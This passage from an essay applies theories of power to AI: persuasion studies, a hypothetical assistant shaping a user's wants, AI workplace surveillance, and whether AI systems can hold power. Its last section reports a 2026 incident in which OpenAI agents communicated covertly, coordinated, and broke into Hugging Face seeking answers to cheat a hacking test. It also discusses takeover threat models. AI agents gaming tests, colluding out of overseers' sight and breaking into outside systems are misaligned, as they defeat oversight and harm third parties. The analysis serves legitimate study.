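These effects fade. In a follow-up with 2,782 people five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The later follow-up was not part of the original plan, but its result is plausible, since people return to the same friends, news and habits after the experiment ends.

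An organization could repeat the conversation, but nobody knows how the effects would add up. They must level off, perhaps after two conversations or perhaps after 20, because 60 monthly conversations that each added a permanent 1.9 points would move someone 114 points on a 100-point scale. Participants were also paid to focus, for nine to 14 minutes on average, on subjects they might otherwise have avoided.

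A larger gap separates these experiments from the power that Lukes described. An opinion about a housing policy is a fairly small part of someone's life, while wants depend on habits, friends and what seems possible. The company in Clear Fork left people few other ways of life to want by owning most of the land for the better part of a century, without out-arguing anybody. To do something comparable, the owner of an AI system would have to be persuasive and also control part of people's surroundings for years.

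AI companies already have some power to shape what people want. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides in a campaign can use the best AI, the companies that build it can favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. AI can also replace human canvassers, who might have refused to argue for a position, as many Norwegian teachers refused to teach Quisling's curriculum.

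### What weeks of use can do

Surveys cited in *Tailored to you* (2026) suggest that about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults use AI daily. Researchers have begun to study the effects of repeated use, but mostly over periods of weeks.

For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings so that some people got a warm version that tried to build a relationship, and others got a cold, formal one. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4. Yet people who had used the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended, and about 6 points more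 inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The warm versions did not improve their mental health or social lives.

One study provides the closest evidence so far that an AI system can increase demand for itself without making people like it more. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The effects on the average user were small, though, and a single conversation had no detectable effect on demand a month later.

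In another trial, run with OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report that the share who would choose AI to discuss a personal matter rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). Answers hardly changed among those who discussed impersonal topics, so the shift seems to come from talking about oneself. The researchers only asked people whom they would talk to and didn't check whom they actually turned to.

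Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied 1,364 Americans over three weeks. Some discussed personal problems with an AI that agreed with them, and others with one that stayed neutral. The first group ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the second group), although they spent as much time with other people.

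Some preferences look more stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people what they had written roughly 22 months earlier about how an AI should behave, and 92% said it still represented their views. People like to seem consistent, so showing them their old answers probably raised the figure. We also can't learn much from this result about how they want to spend their lives. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) follows users for a year, but it looks for associations between their reasons for using AI and later problems. Those associations can't separate the AI's effects on users from what they were already like.

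Even a small shift from confiding in friends to confiding in chatbots could matter politically, because a hidden transcript has to be shared with other people. Someone who complains about her boss to a chatbot may feel better, but she won't discover that her colleagues have the same complaint. She would be closer to the isolated people whose consent Scott thought might be genuine.

### An assistant that never says no

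Suppose an assistant carries out every request from its user, Ruth, and over five years she comes to want whatever it supplies best. Ruth has seven free evenings a week. At the start she spends three with friends, two learning the cello and two on interactive stories that the assistant writes for her. The assistant books the restaurants and finds the cello teacher, but it can't stop friends from cancelling or make practice fun. An evening with friends goes well 50% of the time, the cello 40% and a story 95%. Each year, she gives up one evening of whichever activity disappoints her most often and asks for another story instead.

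| | Friends | Cello | Stories | Evenings that go well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 2 | 2 | 60% |
| After two years | 3 | 0 | 4 | 76% |
| After five years | 0 | 0 | 7 | 95% |

The assistant has not improved at anything. A company that measured success by satisfied requests would see the score rise from 60% to 95% entirely because Ruth had changed. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) makes the related point that people's goals shift over months, while most methods of training and testing language models assume fixed preferences. The numbers here are invented, and Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that real users would tire of the stories, though they might still keep asking for them.

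The assistant has influenced Ruth if she would have wanted something else without it. This condition is easy to meet, and the friend who first lent her a cello also met it.

Whether influence counts as manipulation depends on the method. Lukes reports the complaint that nudging, which means steering people's choices by the way options are presented, bypasses their reasoning and exploits their biases without their noticing. An assistant that only did as Ruth asked would not have manipulated her in this sense. It would have manipulated her if it had ended each story on a cliffhanger just before cello practice, or if, whenever it offered her a story, it had mentioned how often her friends cancel.

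On Lukes's view, any power over Ruth here belongs to the company, not the software. She hasn't resisted it, so on Weber's definition the company's power depends on what would happen if she did. If she asked the assistant to get her back to the cello and it helped, the company would have little power over how she spends her time. If it agreed but kept making the stories harder to put down, and she stayed, the company would have a lot. This would be true even if nobody at the company had thought about cellos, just as the mining company benefited from the valley's resignation though its aim was coal.

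Knowing what similar users want after five years with a different assistant would help settle which of these describes Ruth. A company can randomly give half its new users a version that doesn't try to keep them online, then compare the groups. This is Lukes's counterfactual test with random assignment, which Gaventa could not have used in the valley he studied. It would measure the average effect on users, but not the effect on Ruth.

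The company's records would show what it trained the assistant to do and when it learned that users were dropping their hobbies. If the company knew and could have acted but didn't, Lukes would hold it responsible, even if the effect began by accident.

Ruth could also stop using the assistant for a month. In a 2020 study, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks. The participants spent more time with friends and family and watched more television, and they used Facebook less for weeks after the payments ended. This suggests that some of their earlier use was a habit they didn't especially want back. If Ruth picked up her cello during the month off, that would be a reason to think the assistant had been shaping her wants. But by then her friends may have filled their evenings with other people. In Emerson's terms, she would then depend on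 the assistant because she had lost her alternatives, whether or not it ever persuaded her of anything.

Whether the change was bad for her is a separate question. At the start, Ruth would probably have been horrified by seven evenings of stories. The company hadn't yet influenced her, so that judgment passes Lukes's test, but she also didn't know how good the stories would be, or that she would never be much of a cellist. After five years she knows both, but the company has been shaping her tastes the whole time. Neither judgment is clearly a reliable guide to her real interests. Whether the company has power over her is mostly a factual question, but whether it has harmed her also depends on what makes a life go well.

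### Finding out what one wants

AI might also help people discover their real interests. If a Clear Fork miner had had a chatbot in 1950, he could have asked it how much tax the company paid, what miners earned elsewhere and why earlier strikes had failed. This would have given him a source the company didn't control, which is a large part of the independence that Lukes's test requires. There is some evidence that such conversations can help people correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that when about 2,000 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI, their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. The experiment changed beliefs rather than wants, but the miners' wants depended partly on what they believed they could get.

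The miner would have had trouble telling whether the answers were true. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, how often a persuader's claims were false had almost no relation to whether people felt lied to. He might also have preferred a chatbot that agreed with him. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabeled versions of an AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the one that affirmed their views. Those people tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the version that challenged them were more likely to say that it gave objective advice. Companies that compete for users therefore have a reason to sell the agreeable version.

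It would be worse for the assistant to act on its own theory of what Ruth really wants. If she asks for a story and it books a cello lesson, its designers have overruled her. The old complaint about condescension then applies with more force, because a theorist can only write about people's real interests, while the assistant can act on its view of them. An assistant could instead show Ruth what she said she wanted five years ago and ask whether she still does, much as *PRISM-X* did with its participants. It could also teach her how cliffhangers work. Lukes cites research in which teaching people simple skills, such as understanding risks, did more good than nudging them.

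A company that earns more when Ruth stays up late has little reason to ask her this question, and if it did ask, it could word the question to get the answer it wants. She would do better to take the question to a rival's assistant, or to an open model on her own computer, whose owner doesn't profit from the stories.

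## Surveillance as discipline and as behaviour modification

The company that runs Ruth's assistant has a record of everything she has asked it for. Two theories explain how such a record gives its owner power. In *Discipline & Punish*, the philosopher Michel Foucault (1995) argues that people who know they may be watched start to police themselves. The scholar Shoshana Zuboff argues that a company can use the record to predict and steer people's behaviour, and that this works best when they don't think about being watched.

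### The tower and the plague town

In his book, first published in French in 1975, Foucault calls this self-policing an effect of disciplinary power. He thought this power had spread from armies, schools and workshops through most of society, and that its purpose was to make people useful as well as obedient.

*Discipline and Punish* describes three instruments of discipline: observation, judgement against a norm, and the examination. At the military school in Paris, the latrines had half-doors so that a supervisor could see the pupils' heads and legs. A court decides whether someone broke a law, while a teacher judges how far a pupil falls short of a standard and can punish slowness as well as disobedience. The military school also sorted pupils by conduct, giving the best a silver epaulette and the worst a brown woollen one. The examination combines observation with judgement and ranks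 each person against everyone else.

Foucault's emblem for discipline was the panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century. Its cells form a ring around a tower. Light from the outer windows makes every prisoner visible to an inspector in the tower, while blinds hide the inspector. Bentham wanted power to be "visible and unverifiable". Prisoners who can't tell whether they are being watched have to behave as if they are, and Foucault thought they would end up enforcing the rules on themselves. Almost anyone could do the watching, even the director's servants.

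Bentham planned to reinforce prisoners' uncertainty about being watched with actual punishment. His inspector was to note a prisoner's offences, wait until there were several, and then confront him with the dates and a punishment. Once the prisoners had seen this happen, Bentham expected them to need much less watching.

In an interview reproduced on foucault.info, Foucault connects the number of overseers a panopticon needs with the cost of power. The tower is cheap. He contrasts it with an older and far more expensive system, the late seventeenth-century rules for a town with plague. An official called a syndic locked the people of his street into their houses and called each of them to the window by name every day. His reports went up to the magistrates. The residents knew they were being watched, but this took a syndic for every street and guards at every gate, and a syndic who left his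 post faced death.

AI makes the constant surveillance of Foucault's plague town cheap. Suppose 1,000 employees each write 40 messages a day of 50 words, or 2 million words in all. At 250 words a minute, reading each day's messages would take 133 hours, so the employer would need about 17 full-time readers. A language model could read them for about $3, at an illustrative price of a dollar per million tokens. Some companies already use AI to monitor messages. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when users seem to be planning to hurt someone, it sends their conversations to human reviewers, who may tell the police.

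A model that reads every message raises many false alarms. If 20 of the 40,000 messages break a rule, and the model catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 18 real offences and about 400 innocent messages. Quartz's *The AI surveillance state isn’t coming. It’s here* reports that American school districts let algorithms read pupils' messages for signs of "risk". In Lawrence, Kansas, according to the Associated Press, such a system raised about 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged that almost two-thirds of them were not real problems. Employers and schools therefore still need people to check the alerts, though far fewer than they would need to read every message.

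Complete surveillance also changes how people respond. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which people weigh how much they want to dissent against the risk of punishment. If the authority sees everything, the strength of that wish stops mattering. People bold enough to accept the punishment speak out, and everybody else censors themselves. The model predicts more self-censorship in Russia than in China, other things being equal, because Russia's newer filtering system monitors more. In practice, the two countries also differ in other ways.

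### Whether people know, and whether they absorb the norm

Foucault's mechanism works only on people who know they may be watched. Newspapers provided a natural test in June 2013 when they revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet communications on a huge scale. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism suddenly fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the measure. Researchers call this a chilling effect because reading the articles was legal. The agency's programme had been running for years, so the news about it, rather than the surveillance itself, must have caused the drop.

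The mechanism also requires people to absorb the norm, which is much harder to show. Someone who stops reading about car bombs may have come to think that decent people don't read about them, or may just want to avoid being investigated by the FBI. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that adverts don't reveal the surprise. Tracking has changed his behaviour without changing his views about buying rings.

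A 2016 experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff comes closer to Foucault's idea. She reported that reminding people of government surveillance made them less willing to voice opinions they thought unpopular. Those who considered the surveillance justified held back the most. But she had only 255 participants and asked them what they would say in a hypothetical situation.

A better way to test whether people have absorbed a norm is to stop watching them. Bradley Staats and colleagues studied hand-washing in 42 hospitals where electronic badges recorded whether each member of staff had washed. Washing increased a great deal while the system was on, then fell below its original level when hospitals stopped monitoring individuals. Nurses already believed in clean hands, so this was an easy norm to absorb, but the badges seem to have weakened it.

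Monitoring at work is now common. In a 2025 OECD survey of managers in six countries, 90% of American firms used software to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff, compared with 40% of Japanese firms. In 2022 Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples covering about 23,000 workers and found almost no correlation between electronic monitoring and performance (−0.01) and a small but real correlation with stress (0.11). Another review that year, by Rudolf Siegel and colleagues, found similar results, as well as slightly lower job satisfaction and slightly more misbehaviour among monitored workers.

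Monitoring has worked in some cases, despite these averages. When 392 American restaurants installed software that detected theft by waiters, weekly revenue rose by about 7%, mostly because the existing waiters behaved differently. Theft is easy to define, and the software could prove it. A score for "engagement" or "productivity" is neither clear nor provable, and workers can't absorb a norm nobody has explained to them. Some norms also can't be met by everyone. If a warehouse warns the slowest tenth of its 1,000 workers each week, it will send 100 warnings a week however fast they all become.

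Chase Thiel and colleagues reported in 2021 that monitored American employees were more likely to take unauthorized breaks and damage property, and that people told they were under surveillance cheated more on a test. The researchers attributed this to monitored people feeling less responsible for their own conduct, which is the opposite of what Foucault had predicted.

People resent being monitored by AI more than by other people. Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek ran four experiments with about 1,200 people in 2024. In one, more than 30% of those monitored by AI criticized the monitoring, compared with 7% of those monitored by a person. The difference shrank when the researchers presented the AI as a source of helpful feedback. Job applicants behave more as Foucault would expect. In 12 studies with over 13,000 participants, Jonas Goergen and colleagues (2025) found that people who believed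 an AI was assessing them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive. They guessed at the norm and adjusted to it without being told to, though they may have gone back to normal after the test.

Workers also evade surveillance. In 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees for faking keyboard activity. In 2021 the news site Motherboard reported that some drivers delivering for Amazon covered the AI cameras in their vans with stickers. Another driver adapted to the camera but kept his own idea of safe driving. He stopped twice at each stop sign, once where the system required it and once where he could see the traffic.

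There is good evidence that people change their behaviour when they know they are under surveillance, but only weak evidence that they adopt its standards as their own. If employees comply only while the system is running, their employer has to keep it running, and AI makes that affordable. But discipline is worth paying for only if the employer or ruler needs people's work. An employer that has replaced its staff has nobody to train, and a ruler who no longer needs citizens' work only has to prevent unrest.

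### The case against the tower

The Canadian sociologist Kevin Haggerty argued in 2006 that so many scholars relied on the panopticon that they noticed only the features of surveillance that fitted it, and applied the model to cases that didn't. Much surveillance, such as tracking for marketing, health or entertainment, has nothing to do with training anyone. Sometimes the many watch the few, as viewers watch politicians. Much surveillance also works best if its targets don't know about it.

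In 2000, Haggerty and Richard Ericson proposed a different model, in which organizations combine scattered records of a person into a "data double" and make decisions about the double. For example, a bank may refuse someone a loan because of where she shops. The refusal doesn't teach her to behave differently, and she may never find out the reason for it. The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze similarly argued in 1990 that controlling access with passwords was replacing the training of individuals.

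Foucault has a partial answer in the plague town, where magistrates ruled largely through files. But the residents knew about the files, and his theory explains little about people who don't know they are being watched. Zuboff designed her theory for such people.

### Power without belief

Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) describes how a company records what people do while they use its services, and keeps more of this data than it needs to run the services. She calls the extra data behavioural surplus. The company trains models on it to predict what people will do, and sells the predictions, mostly to advertisers. Advertisers pay more for predictions that come true, so the company starts nudging people to do what it predicted. One of her examples is the mobile game Pokémon Go, whose makers charged businesses for each player the game brought to their premises.

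Zuboff calls the resulting power instrumentarian because it works through instruments that record and modify behaviour. She contrasts it with totalitarian power, which aimed to control people's inner lives. An instrumentarian company doesn't mind what its users believe, as long as they click, buy or turn up. Her most extreme example comes from Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, who pointed out that a lender could stop a car from starting when its buyer misses payments. This control works even if the buyer doesn't fear an inspector or feel guilty about the debt.

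The difference is easiest to see in one case. Suppose a delivery company wants a driver, Marek, to work late on Fridays.

| Kind of power | What the app does | Does Marek need to know? | Does he need to believe anything? | If the app goes down for a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disciplinary (Foucault) | Scores his shifts, without saying which ones count most | Yes | Yes, that a good driver works Fridays | He still works Fridays, at least for a while |
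| Instrumentarian (Zuboff) | Predicts that he is about to go home and offers him $6 to stay | No | No | He goes home early |
| Preference shaping (Lukes) | Spends years telling him that hustling is freedom | No | Yes, that late Fridays are what he wants | He still works Fridays and would defend it |

Real apps mix all three. In 2017 the *New York Times* reported that Uber drivers who tried to log off might see a message that they were $10 short of earning $330. A driver could adopt that figure as a target, or stay out another half-hour without thinking. As with Ruth, a month without the app would be a useful test. However, a driver who needs the money might work Fridays anyway, which Emerson would explain by dependence.

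Prediction makes steering drivers profitable. Suppose 1,000 drivers are out at ten o'clock on a Friday. Of these, 600 will keep working anyway, 250 will go home anyway, and 150 will stay only for a $6 bonus. If the company offers the bonus to everybody, 750 drivers collect it, so each of the 150 extra drivers costs $30. If the company offers it only to 200 drivers picked by a model, and 100 of them stay because of the bonus while the other 100 would have stayed anyway, each extra driver costs $12. The company saves money by targeting the bonus, without changing how drivers feel about working Fridays.

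Instrumentarian power requires almost no staff who could refuse, since no manager has to persuade a worker to stay. It still depends on the people it steers, because a company that earns money when people buy things has little use for predictions about people with no income.

### Votes and moods

Zuboff relies heavily on two experiments that Facebook ran on its users. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million people a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had clicked a button saying they had voted. Robert Bond and colleagues matched some of the users to public voting records. People who saw their friends' faces were 0.39% more likely to vote than people who saw no message, and a reminder without the faces had no effect. The researchers estimated that the message produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and, with less certainty, another 280,000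 through friends of the people who saw it.

For a week in January 2012, Facebook adjusted how many emotional posts 689,003 people saw. Those who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and those who saw fewer negative posts used slightly fewer negative words. The users didn't know about the experiment. Zuboff considers this more important than the size of the effect, and takes it as proof that a company can change people's behaviour without their awareness. The experiment does show that, but a change of one word in a thousand is poor evidence of control, and what people post may not match how they feel.

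### Whether the advertising works

Targeted advertising is the main business that Zuboff describes, so its effects are the best test of her theory. Targeting does help sellers. Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues studied more than 70,000 advertisers on Meta's platforms and found that losing data on what people did on other websites and apps would raise the median cost of winning a customer by about a third. The data is therefore very valuable to Meta, but targeting can lower the cost of winning a customer even if nearly everyone who sees the advert is unaffected.

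Some advertising has almost no effect. When eBay stopped buying search adverts that appeared when people typed its name, nearly all the visitors who would have clicked on them came through the ordinary results instead. Political adverts may be no more effective. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) removed them from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election, in a study of about 37,000 people on Facebook and 26,000 on Instagram. They found no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates, political knowledge or donations. But people still saw adverts elsewhere, and minds are probably hardest to change in a presidential race.

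In February 2026 OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT with American users on its free plan and cheapest paid plan. It labelled the adverts, placed them below the answers, and promised that they would not influence the answers and that it would not sell conversations to advertisers. Anthropic said the same month that it would keep Claude free of adverts. Since December 2025 Meta has used conversations with its AI assistant to choose which adverts and posts people see on its other services, though not in the European Union or Britain.

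Zuboff's theory fits chatbots better than social media. People tell chatbots about their debts and marriages in full sentences, which gives a company much better material for prediction than a list of clicks. The chatbot that advises them can also advertise to them. Brian Tang and colleagues tested this with 179 people, some of whom used a chatbot that worked products into its answers. Participants often failed to notice the adverts, and rated answers with unlabelled adverts more highly. When they learned about the adverts, they called them manipulative. OpenAI's promise to keep adverts out of the answers therefore matters a great deal, and outsiders would struggle to check whether the company keeps it.

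### Hype and capitalism

The Belarusian writer Evgeny Morozov attacked Zuboff's book in a 2019 review in *The Baffler*. He thought her argument was circular, because she explains companies' behaviour by the imperatives of surveillance capitalism and then treats that behaviour as evidence of the imperatives. He also thought she misses what surveillance capitalism shares with the kinder, customer-serving capitalism she compares it with. In his view, Google collects data to make money and keep rivals out, the same motives that drive any company, and switching to subscriptions would end the tracking that worries Zuboff but leave Google just as powerful.

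A defender of Zuboff can accept most of this. Ordinary greed may explain why companies collect data, but not what the data lets them do to people, which is the part of her theory that concerns power. Marek gets his $6 offer whether or not the company is a new kind of capitalist. Morozov's objection is stronger against her remedies, because banning behavioural predictions would do little about a company on which powerful people depend for computing.

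Cory Doctorow, a Canadian writer, made a different objection in 2020. He thought Zuboff believed advertising companies' sales pitch that they can change minds. According to a Facebook document leaked in Australia in 2017, for instance, the company could tell when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook said it didn't offer advertisers targeting based on emotions. The document shows what somebody wanted advertisers to think, not that such targeting works. Doctorow instead blamed monopoly, since a search engine with no serious rival can mislead people without any special insight into their minds.

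The advertising studies mostly support Doctorow. Zuboff's defenders can reply that weak methods may improve, and that conversational AI has already changed opinions far more than adverts do, at least for a while. They can also reply that instrumentarian power doesn't depend on persuasion, since locking a car stops the driver every time, whatever the driver believes. Her theory is stronger where a company controls what people can do, as it does with drivers' jobs, than where it only shows them messages.

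### Small effects on many people

In 2022 the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar proposed a way past this argument. They use the term "automated influence" for the use of AI to analyse people's data and target them based on the results, and argue that critics focus too much on its effects on individuals. In their view, each person's data is nearly worthless alone, so a company that takes it in exchange for free email hardly exploits that person. Similarly, an advert that fails 99 times in 100 is a minor wrong to the person who sees it. They think the serious objections concern how the whole system changes the distribution of power.

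Benn and Lazar use consent as one example. Suppose a model needs data from only one person in five to learn which harmless habits go with which private facts. Once that fifth has agreed, the company can infer private facts about everybody else from the little that any website can see. People then lose convenience and gain almost nothing by refusing, so their agreement doesn't justify much. The only real alternative is to stay off the internet. Benn and Lazar conclude that societies have to decide collectively how companies may use data.

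Benn and Lazar make a similar argument about manipulation. The Facebook experiment produced roughly one direct extra vote for every thousand people who saw the message, which is too small an effect for any one voter to complain about. But if a platform showed such a message only to 2 million supporters of one party, it would add about 2,000 votes. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, and that won him the presidency. Benn and Lazar call this stochastic manipulation, because its effect on the group is fairly predictable even though its effect on each person is a matter of chance.

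This also answers part of Doctorow's objection, since weak influence on each person can still add up to power over a population. But this power depends on a close contest and an opponent who can't do the same. If both parties buy the same adverts, the effects may cancel out.

Hamilton goes further and argues that companies threaten people's freedom even if they never interfere with them. He borrows from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and answer to nobody. Republicans call this domination, by which they mean unaccountable power, whereas Weber meant the likelihood of obedience. On this view, the small effects in the studies are irrelevant, because what matters is whether users can hold a company to account. This is a good reason to want laws, but it makes the complaint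 very broad, since a supermarket can also rearrange its shelves without asking anyone.

Benn and Lazar add that attempts to influence people can do damage even when they fail. People who believe that algorithms have programmed their opponents have less reason to argue with those opponents. Only the companies know how well the methods work, so the public has to guess. Allcott and his colleagues could remove political adverts from thousands of feeds because Meta agreed to the experiment.

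## Whether an AI system can itself hold power

Meta could remove political adverts from thousands of feeds because it owns the software that puts them there. Classic theories of power similarly assume that when a system influences people, the power belongs to a person or organization behind it. This assumption is harder to defend for AI agents, which can work on a task for days in ways that nobody chose.

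### Why the theories need a person

Weber defined power and domination in terms of people. Power requires someone with a will, and domination requires someone who gives commands and others who have an interest in obeying them. He also defined action as human behaviour that means something to the person doing it, and thought that a machine made sense only through the purposes of the people who built and used it. On this view, a mechanical loom that ruined hand weavers had no power over them, but the mill owner did. Weber treated organizations in much the same way, reading "France wants peace" as shorthand for what certain French people were doing.

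In Circus Bazaar, Lukes explicitly ties power to agents, because we hold the powerful responsible and assume that their power serves their interests. He declines to predict AI's effects, but he endorses the 2025 argument by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans that large models are a cultural and social technology. On this view, models give people access to what other people have worked out, as print, libraries and markets do. Unlike intelligent agents, they cannot tell truth from falsehood, revise their picture of the world when they get new evidence, or develop new goals, however large they get. Lukes adds that models lack independent judgement, meaning the ability to distinguish what is morally wrong from what merely breaks a custom.

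Independent judgement matters for blame, but requiring it for power seems too strict. A dictator who can't see the moral difference between murder and bad manners still has power. Goals matter more for power, because it is hard to see how anything without them could have a will.

### A fourth kind of actor

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that some AI systems already count as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. They base this on how the systems function, without claiming that AI is conscious or a person, and point out that courts came to treat companies as actors without believing that companies had souls. To pass their test, an entity must make others adjust their behaviour to it, produce outputs that others treat as decisions, and be hard to bypass. A fraud-detection system that leads a bank to freeze an account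 passes, but a market doesn't, because it has no clear boundaries and makes no decisions of its own.

They divide power into five kinds, which resemble Mann's four sources with ideological power split in two.

| Kind of power | What it controls | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Money, labour and other resources | Software that buys supplies without a person's approval |
| Epistemic | Data and information systems | A model that infers facts about people from their data |
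| Narrative | Opinions and how people interpret facts | A feed that decides which posts people see |
| Authoritative | Obedience that rests on accepted legitimacy | A diagnostic system that doctors rely on |
| Physical | Movement, force and access to places | Robots |

In each of these examples, some company, doctor or official could replace the system, which weakens the comparison with companies and states. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' own cases illustrate this. In 2020 the UK government cancelled exams and used an algorithm to set pupils' grades, then dropped the algorithm after a public outcry. Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that had marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

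Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues take such cases to show that AI's legitimacy is fragile, because AI borrows it from the people who rely on it. An official who makes a mistake can explain, apologize and promise to do better, whereas an apology from a chatbot binds nobody. This is a good point about legitimacy, but it counts against calling the grading algorithm an actor. They could reply that ministers abolish government agencies too, but the staff of a threatened agency lobby, leak and go to court, while the algorithm put up no resistance.

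### Being able to do things and controlling people

*Computational Authority in Platform Society* (Airoldi, 2023) reviews how sociologists have applied the distinction between power to do things and power over people to machine learning. Some hold what Airoldi calls a networked view, in which a system's ability to act is inseparable from the people and objects around it. The classic example, from Bruno Latour, is the heavy weight that hotels attach to room keys so that guests return them. The weight does some of the manager's work, but only as part of an arrangement the manager set up.

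Others take a cultural view, arguing that a learning system picks up patterns from human behaviour and then makes choices its developers never made, as when trading programs deal with one another unsupervised. Airoldi warns that this makes it easier for developers and managers to escape responsibility by saying they had no control.

Airoldi also describes four forms of power over people:

- **Hidden coercion**, as when a model rejects a loan application and the applicant never learns why.
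- **Authority** that people knowingly accept, as when a surgeon follows a system's advice.
- **Reinforcement of existing inequalities**, as when search results repeat racial stereotypes.
- **Shaping what kind of person someone becomes**, as when students learn to write in ways that satisfy plagiarism software.

Airoldi quotes Weber's definition of power, which refers to an actor's will, but none of these forms of power requires the system to have a will, and in the lending example the will is the bank's. These are mostly cases of people exercising power through software, sometimes without much thought.

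Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks a different question: if AI systems did gain power, would people lose it? A tempting argument says yes:

1. Whenever one side gains power, another side loses it.
2. AI systems will gain power.
3. So people will probably lose power.

The argument fails because the meaning of "power" changes between its steps. Power over others always comes at somebody's expense. But people usually expect AI systems to seek power because money and technology help with almost any goal, and these give power to do things. A researcher who cures cancer gains a great deal of this second kind of power without taking any from anyone.

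Bales sees two ways to repair the argument. AI systems might try to control people to use their labour, or to stop them from interfering. Either motive makes sense only for systems of middling ability, which are strong enough to control people but still need their work or fear their resistance. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone. It fits Emerson's theory well, since a system that doesn't depend on people has no reason to control them. Even inside the zone, AI systems might find that trade takes fewer resources and is safer than force, as countries often do.

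AI systems might also take land, energy or money that people need. This doesn't involve controlling anyone, so it could happen even if AI systems were so capable that people were neither useful nor a threat to them.

People could be harmed by falling under illegitimate control, losing the means to build a good life, or losing their say in where civilization is heading. Bales thinks the most extreme outcomes are plausible mainly if AI systems have goals that stretch far into the future and always require more resources. A system whose only goal is to advise on one share trade in the next minute needs few resources. He considers the case for expecting unlimited goals speculative and leaves the question open.

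### The break-in at Hugging Face

These positions need to explain the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. At the end of that month, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had been looking for answers to a test of their hacking skills, which made the break-in sound like ordinary cheating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found something stranger. Two of the three work at METR and the other at the AI safety organization Redwood Research.

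OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. More than half of those 1,200 joined the break-in at Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra had expected to find that a few agents had broken out separately (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026).

The agents seem to have wanted to learn how the test was scored because many had tasks they couldn't solve. They had found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but expected the scoring software to check how they got them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the software made no such check, so the operation did nothing for their scores. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

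The agents also organized themselves. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and others passed work further down. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that started with this coordinator. Some agents recruited others for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' chances of passing. Discipline was uneven, and one agent complained that others had ignored its requests to pause. A few agents refused to take part because they considered the break-in unethical.

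Words like "expected" and "refused" describe what the agents wrote as they worked and what they then did. Part of the dispute is whether anything more lay behind those words.

The evidence is limited. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could also redact their report, though they took no payment and said that any important redactions were marked.

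### Whose power it was

| Theory | Was it power? | Whose? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber | Only if an agent's goal counts as a will | The agents', or nobody's | Whether the agents would have stopped if OpenAI had told them to |
| Dahl | Yes, if one agent changed what another did | The coordinating agents' | Whether the others would have done the same anyway |
| Emerson | Yes, briefly, over Hugging Face | The agents', though OpenAI had far more power over them | Whether agents could run on computers that nobody would switch off |
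| Mann | The beginnings of a network | The agents' | Whether the network had resources of its own |
| Castells | Yes, because agents set one another's goals | The agents' | Whether OpenAI's training had already set those goals |
| Lukes | Only if somebody was responsible | OpenAI's | What its managers knew, and when |
| Fourth actor | Yes, because others had to respond | The AI systems' | Whether OpenAI could easily have overruled them |

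OpenAI describes the break-in as the kind of action "that no human directed". The agents spent days getting past Hugging Face's defences, which looks very much like getting one's way despite resistance, so it is hard to accept that nobody used power against the company. But Weber's definition implies this if software can't have a will, and the break-in would then be more like a flood.

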